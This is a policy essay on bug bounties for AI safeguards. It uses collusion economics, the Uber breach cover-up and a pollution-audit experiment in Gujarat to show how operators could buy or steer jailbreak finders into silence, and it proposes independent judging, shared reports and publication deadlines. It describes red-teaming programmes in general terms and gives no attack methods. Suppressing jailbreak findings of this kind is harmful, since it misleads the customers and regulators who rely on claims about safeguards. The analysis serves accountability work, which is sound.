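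Other evidence suggests that payment and goodwill can coexist. One bounty finder whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed reported bugs regardless of payment because "I just want to make companies secure." Finders also kept sending valid reports to curl after it stopped paying, though better AI tools make that case hard to interpret. At DEF CON, small payments seem to have kept at least one person involved. A direct test would compare the number of unpaid reports before and after an operator introduced a bounty, but only operators have those figures.

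For AI safeguards, the conditions attached to the money may put off more volunteers than the money does. Gleave points out that finders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons-related bounties must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading against criteria they can't see. Someone whose main aim is to warn the public has good reason to stay away. Operators could keep an unpaid route open alongside the bounty, with no non-disclosure agreement and a date after which the finder may publish. They would then have to check reports from people they hadn't vetted, and some jailbreaks would become public before anyone had repaired the safeguard.

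## Collusion and control by the operator

A finder who knows that a safeguard has failed can report the failure or sell their silence to the operator. If the operator offers enough, both gain, but customers and regulators lose because they go on relying on a false claim.

### The price of silence

Economists treat collusion as a problem with three parties. Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* describes a principal who hires a supervisor to find out how well an agent is working. For AI safeguards, the public or a regulator is the principal, the finder is the supervisor and the operator is the agent.

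One of Tirole's examples is an engineer who samples a worker's output and tells the firm how many pieces are faulty. If the firm can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer then gains nothing by lying. If the engineer and the worker can pay each other secretly, they do better by hiding the faults and splitting the proceeds. The engineer's reports are then worthless if the firm has no other way to learn about quality. They become useful if the firm later observes something that depends on quality, because it can tie the engineer's pay to that.

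Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, apply the idea to an agency that regulates a company. The agency can hide evidence but can't forge it. That fits jailbreaks fairly well, since a judge can rerun one to see whether it works. A simplified version of their condition for bounties is that the operator can buy a finder's silence when

*L* − *C* > *R*

where *L* is what the operator loses if the failure becomes public, *C* the expected cost of paying secretly, including the risk of exposure, and *R* the reward the finder gives up by keeping quiet.

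Suppose a public body offers $50,000 for reporting a failure that would cost the operator $10 million if it became public. The operator could secretly pay the finder to stay silent, but the deal has a 20% chance of coming to light, in which case the operator would lose the $10 million anyway and pay a $5 million penalty. The operator's expected loss from exposure, *C*, is 20% of $15 million, or $3 million. It can therefore offer the finder up to $7 million, 140 times the reward. To rule out a deal, the public body would have to raise its reward to $7 million or the penalty to almost $40 million.

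If the operator pays the $50,000 through its own bounty and the rules forbid publication, it doesn't need a secret deal, because the same payment gets it both the finding and the outsider's silence.

Laffont and Tirole find that the best response to collusion includes reducing what the company stands to gain from it. A regulator could do this by treating operators leniently when they disclose a failure themselves. If prompt disclosure and repair cost the operator only $1 million, it would not risk an expected loss of $3 million to hide the failure, however little the finder would accept to keep quiet. However, lowering the cost of failure gives operators less reason to build good safeguards.

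Several independent finders make silence much more expensive. Even if only the first person to report gets the reward, the operator has to pay each of them at least $50,000, because anyone who breaks a deal that the others keep will be first. Each deal can also come to light separately. With the same 20% risk per finder, the figures are:

| Finders who know of the failure | Chance that at least one deal comes out | Least they would accept in total | Most the operator could pay in total |
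|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $50,000 | $7.0 million |
| 2 | 36% | $100,000 | $4.6 million |
| 3 | 49% | $150,000 | $2.7 million |
| 4 | 59% | $200,000 | $1.1 million |
| 5 | 67% | $250,000 | Nothing |

The risk of exposure is the main deterrent to buying the finders' silence, and the extra payments hardly matter. In practice the operator might give up sooner, because any one finder can demand most of the money by threatening to disclose the failure, which would make everyone else's silence worthless.

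The finders have to be independent of one another. Five testers count as one if they work at the same company and its director signs the contract. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) reaches a related result, that splitting oversight among several regulators can make collusion easier to prevent.

An operator can influence testers without secretly paying them. Laffont and Tirole consider the hope of a future job with the company they oversee a more common influence on officials than bribes. A professional tester might hope for another contract, early access to the next model or a job at the operator, and could play down a finding without anyone proposing a deal. Tirole adds that long relationships make such unspoken understandings easier to maintain. This is a reason to change testers regularly, although a new team needs time to learn the system.

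### Uber's $100,000 payment

Uber is the best-documented case of a company using a bounty to buy silence. After a data breach in 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Uber's security and its public statements about that security. Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in April 2015 and testified to the FTC under oath on 4 November 2016.

Ten days later, hackers emailed Sullivan to say they had broken in again. They had taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and wanted a six-figure payment.

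Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin that December, through the outside firm that administered its bounty programme. A former federal prosecutor told the Daily Journal that this was ten times the normal amount. In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that presented the theft as vulnerability research and falsely stated that they had taken no data. They first signed under pseudonyms, but Uber identified them in January 2017 and had them sign again under their real names.

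Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, knew that the hackers had signed, but Uber's general counsel did not know. Sullivan also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data were encrypted, though the breach had shown that some were not.

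Uber kept the breach secret for a year. A new chief executive, hired in autumn 2017, found out what had happened despite Sullivan's false account, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. By then the hackers, left free by Uber's silence, had also broken into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to extort money from it.

The FTC proposed a settlement with Uber in August 2017 without knowing about the second breach. In April 2018 it replaced that settlement with a stricter one, which also covers how Uber responds to outside vulnerability reports and what records it keeps of its bounty programme.

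In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision (concealing a felony). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (prosecutors' announcement, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*). A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November (Ninth Circuit, *USA v. Sullivan*, 2025). The Supreme Court denied his petition to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

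### What separates a private bounty from concealment

Sullivan argued on appeal that the non-disclosure agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that only permission at the time of access counts. If companies could grant permission retroactively, it reasoned, they could also withdraw it retroactively and turn an honest finder into a criminal. Thieves could steal data and then insist that the victim rewrite its bounty rules to cover them.

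The FTC contrasted a legitimate bounty, which rewards responsible disclosure, with Uber's payment to hackers who had exploited a vulnerability to steal data. Uber at first said it had paid them under its bounty programme, but its chief information security officer told a Senate committee in February 2018 that the payment didn't fit the programme, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest.

The false paperwork also counted against Sullivan. The court said that an agreement meant to legalise the access would have described the incident accurately, including the download. Uber accepted that it had a duty to tell the FTC, which was investigating the same kind of weakness.

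A private bounty is therefore lawful, even if it is confidential, as long as the company gives permission first, the finder stays within the rules, the records are accurate, and the company tells any authority it has a duty to tell.

An AI operator that bought an authorised tester's silence about a jailbreak might commit neither of Sullivan's offences, because the tester would have committed no felony to conceal and obstruction requires a pending official proceeding. The operator would face much greater legal risk if it told an agency already investigating its safeguards that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It could also break California's SB 53 by making a false public statement about catastrophic risk.

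### Control without a bribe

The ordinary rules of a private bounty let the operator choose the testers, grant access, judge the reports and forbid publication. Each of these powers has a legitimate use, but together they let the operator suppress a bad result without falsifying anything, so operators rarely need to bribe anyone.

Suppose an operator invites 12 finders and one of them submits a universal jailbreak. The operator rejects it because it set off an internal alert. The finder thinks the rules allowed jailbreaks that set off alerts, but the non-disclosure agreement prevents them from asking an outside expert. The operator can then announce that the programme produced no qualifying universal jailbreak. That would be true under its own ruling, and nobody outside could tell that the finder disputed the ruling.

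A tester who can't publish a finding can still warn readers if the agreement allows them to disclose that something was withheld. METR, for example, could tell readers about Anthropic's redactions, so they knew to treat the published part with caution. Readers get no such warning if the agreement also forbids the tester from disclosing that a finding exists.

US securities law limits what such agreements can forbid. Since 2011 an SEC rule has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact SEC staff about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects outsiders as well as employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it first. A bounty agreement with no exception for the SEC could raise the same problem.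 But the rule doesn't protect a finder who wants to warn customers, a journalist or another agency.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements broke this rule. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. They also objected to a ban on disparaging the company that made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the disparagement terms from its exit process.

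The alleged waiver is the most important part for collusion. If enforceable, it would reduce *R* to zero before the employee had discovered anything, so the operator could buy the employee's silence for very little.

Under the False Claims Act, a relator can drop a qui tam suit only if the court and the attorney general both consent in writing, so the defendant can't simply pay the relator to drop it. Appeals courts disagree about whether the government keeps its veto once it has declined to take over the case. A company can still try to buy a release before anyone files, but courts have generally refused to enforce such a release if the government didn't already know about the allegations, because enforcing it would let companies privately settle frauds against the public.

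### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that independence changes what inspectors report comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

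In practice the system barely worked. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some audits cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200–300). For most plants, the price was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so auditors were presumably making up some of the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, 233 plants according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programmes. The new system changed four things:

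- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

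Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. Back-checks showed that they falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new system also reported pollution readings 50–70% higher than auditors in the comparison group did.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports for the two groups of plants, they found that the same people reported more honestly when the plant neither chose nor paid them and somebody might check their work. The difference between the systems therefore wasn't due to better auditors.

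An independent survey about six months after the last audit found that plants under the new system had also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator kept those for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Non-experimental evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool, without random assignment or back-checks, would have much weaker support from this study.

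### Independent funders and judges

A comparable scheme for AI would collect money from operators under a formula, pay testers a flat fee from the pool and assign them at random. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. This is enough to deter systematic dishonesty, because a tester who falsified ten results would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

The comparison would be harder than in Gujarat, because operators update models and a jailbreak may work only sometimes. The operator would have to keep the tested version and its filter settings available until the second team had finished. The organisers would need to know how much two honest teams' results normally differ before accusing anyone.

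Gujarat had two other advantages. The regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity, whereas an AI operator can usually turn a tester away. There were also enough qualified auditors to assign at random. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks and all three want future work from the operator, choosing among them at random won't make them independent.

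Independent judging would be easier to introduce. The operator could deposit the full prize money with an outside panel before the bounty opens, and the panel would decide which reports qualify. The operator could contest a ruling but not overrule it. It would get unspent money back only after the programme ended. The panel would need experts who don't depend on the operator for other work, and their time would add to the cost.

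### Legal protection for testers

Even if the judges are independent, people may be afraid to test the system. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as a computer crime. However, the policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover testing a model for dangerous medical advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing testers or closing their accounts.

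The ruling against Sullivan gives testers some protection, because a company can't make past access illegal by changing its rules later. But the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a bounty programme counts as permission. Operators could settle the question for their own systems by promising in writing, before testing begins, not to sue people who follow published rules.

In 2024, Longpre and other researchers called for such a promise, and for a second one that companies would not suspend the accounts of good-faith testers. The second may matter more for AI, since a tester without an account can't work. Operators reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be testing. They could ask testers to register their accounts first, or let an outside body review suspensions afterwards. Registration is quicker, but the operator then knows whom it might want to influence.

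### Copies of reports and deadlines for publication

The simplest way to make it hard for an operator to buy a finder's silence is to ensure that someone else already has the report. Longpre and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate with other organisations. But organisations that receive a report don't share it by default, so a finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to file with each one separately.

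The tool FLARE-AI produces one standardised report that the finder can send to several developers, coordinating bodies and public incident databases at once. Its design drew on comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was meant to save effort and speed up repairs rather than to prevent collusion, but a report that several organisations hold is much harder to suppress than one that only the operator holds.

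Sending the extra copies is optional, and FLARE-AI also lets finders download a report without sending it to anyone. This suits finders who want to handle disclosure themselves, but it doesn't stop a finder from selling the report. To address this, a bounty could accept reports only through an independent coordinator, which would keep a copy of every report eligible for a reward. A finder could still approach the operator privately, but both would know that any payment was outside the programme, and it would look suspicious if discovered.

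A publication deadline reduces what silence is worth to the operator. If the coordinator will publish after 90 days whatever happens, customers will learn of the failure by then, and the operator can only postpone its $10 million loss. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a 90-day postponement is worth about $250,000. That is still five times a $50,000 reward, and the delay could be worth much more if the operator were about to sell shares or win a contract.

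The deadline starts only when the coordinator receives the report, so it has no effect if the finder never files. The scheme therefore still needs several finders, or a reward high enough to make filing attractive.

### Dangerous information

Operators' strongest objection is that each extra copy of a dangerous report, such as a working jailbreak for biological weapons, creates another chance of a leak. If ten organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be nearly 10%. Child-safety experts also warned Longpre and colleagues that reporting systems could accidentally distribute abuse images.

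Secrecy is also risky when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If only one operator receives the report, it can repair its safeguards while the others remain exposed. Similarly, Uber's agreement with the hackers who breached it protected Uber's reputation but didn't protect Lynda.com.

The coordinator can give different parties different amounts of information. One government institute with secure storage could hold the full method and confirm that it works. Other affected operators would receive enough to test their own models. The public would learn only which model and version failed, which claim the failure contradicted, when the finder reported it and whether the operator had repaired it. Attackers would still learn that a weakness exists, so a short delay before publication is reasonable.

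A fixed deadline also suits AI less well than ordinary software, because an operator may not be able to repair a jailbreak in 90 days, or ever. The coordinator could still announce the failure on time and keep the method secret indefinitely. If even the announcement would be dangerous, the operator could ask for an extension, but the coordinator should decide whether to grant it and should publish the number of extensions granted and the length of each.
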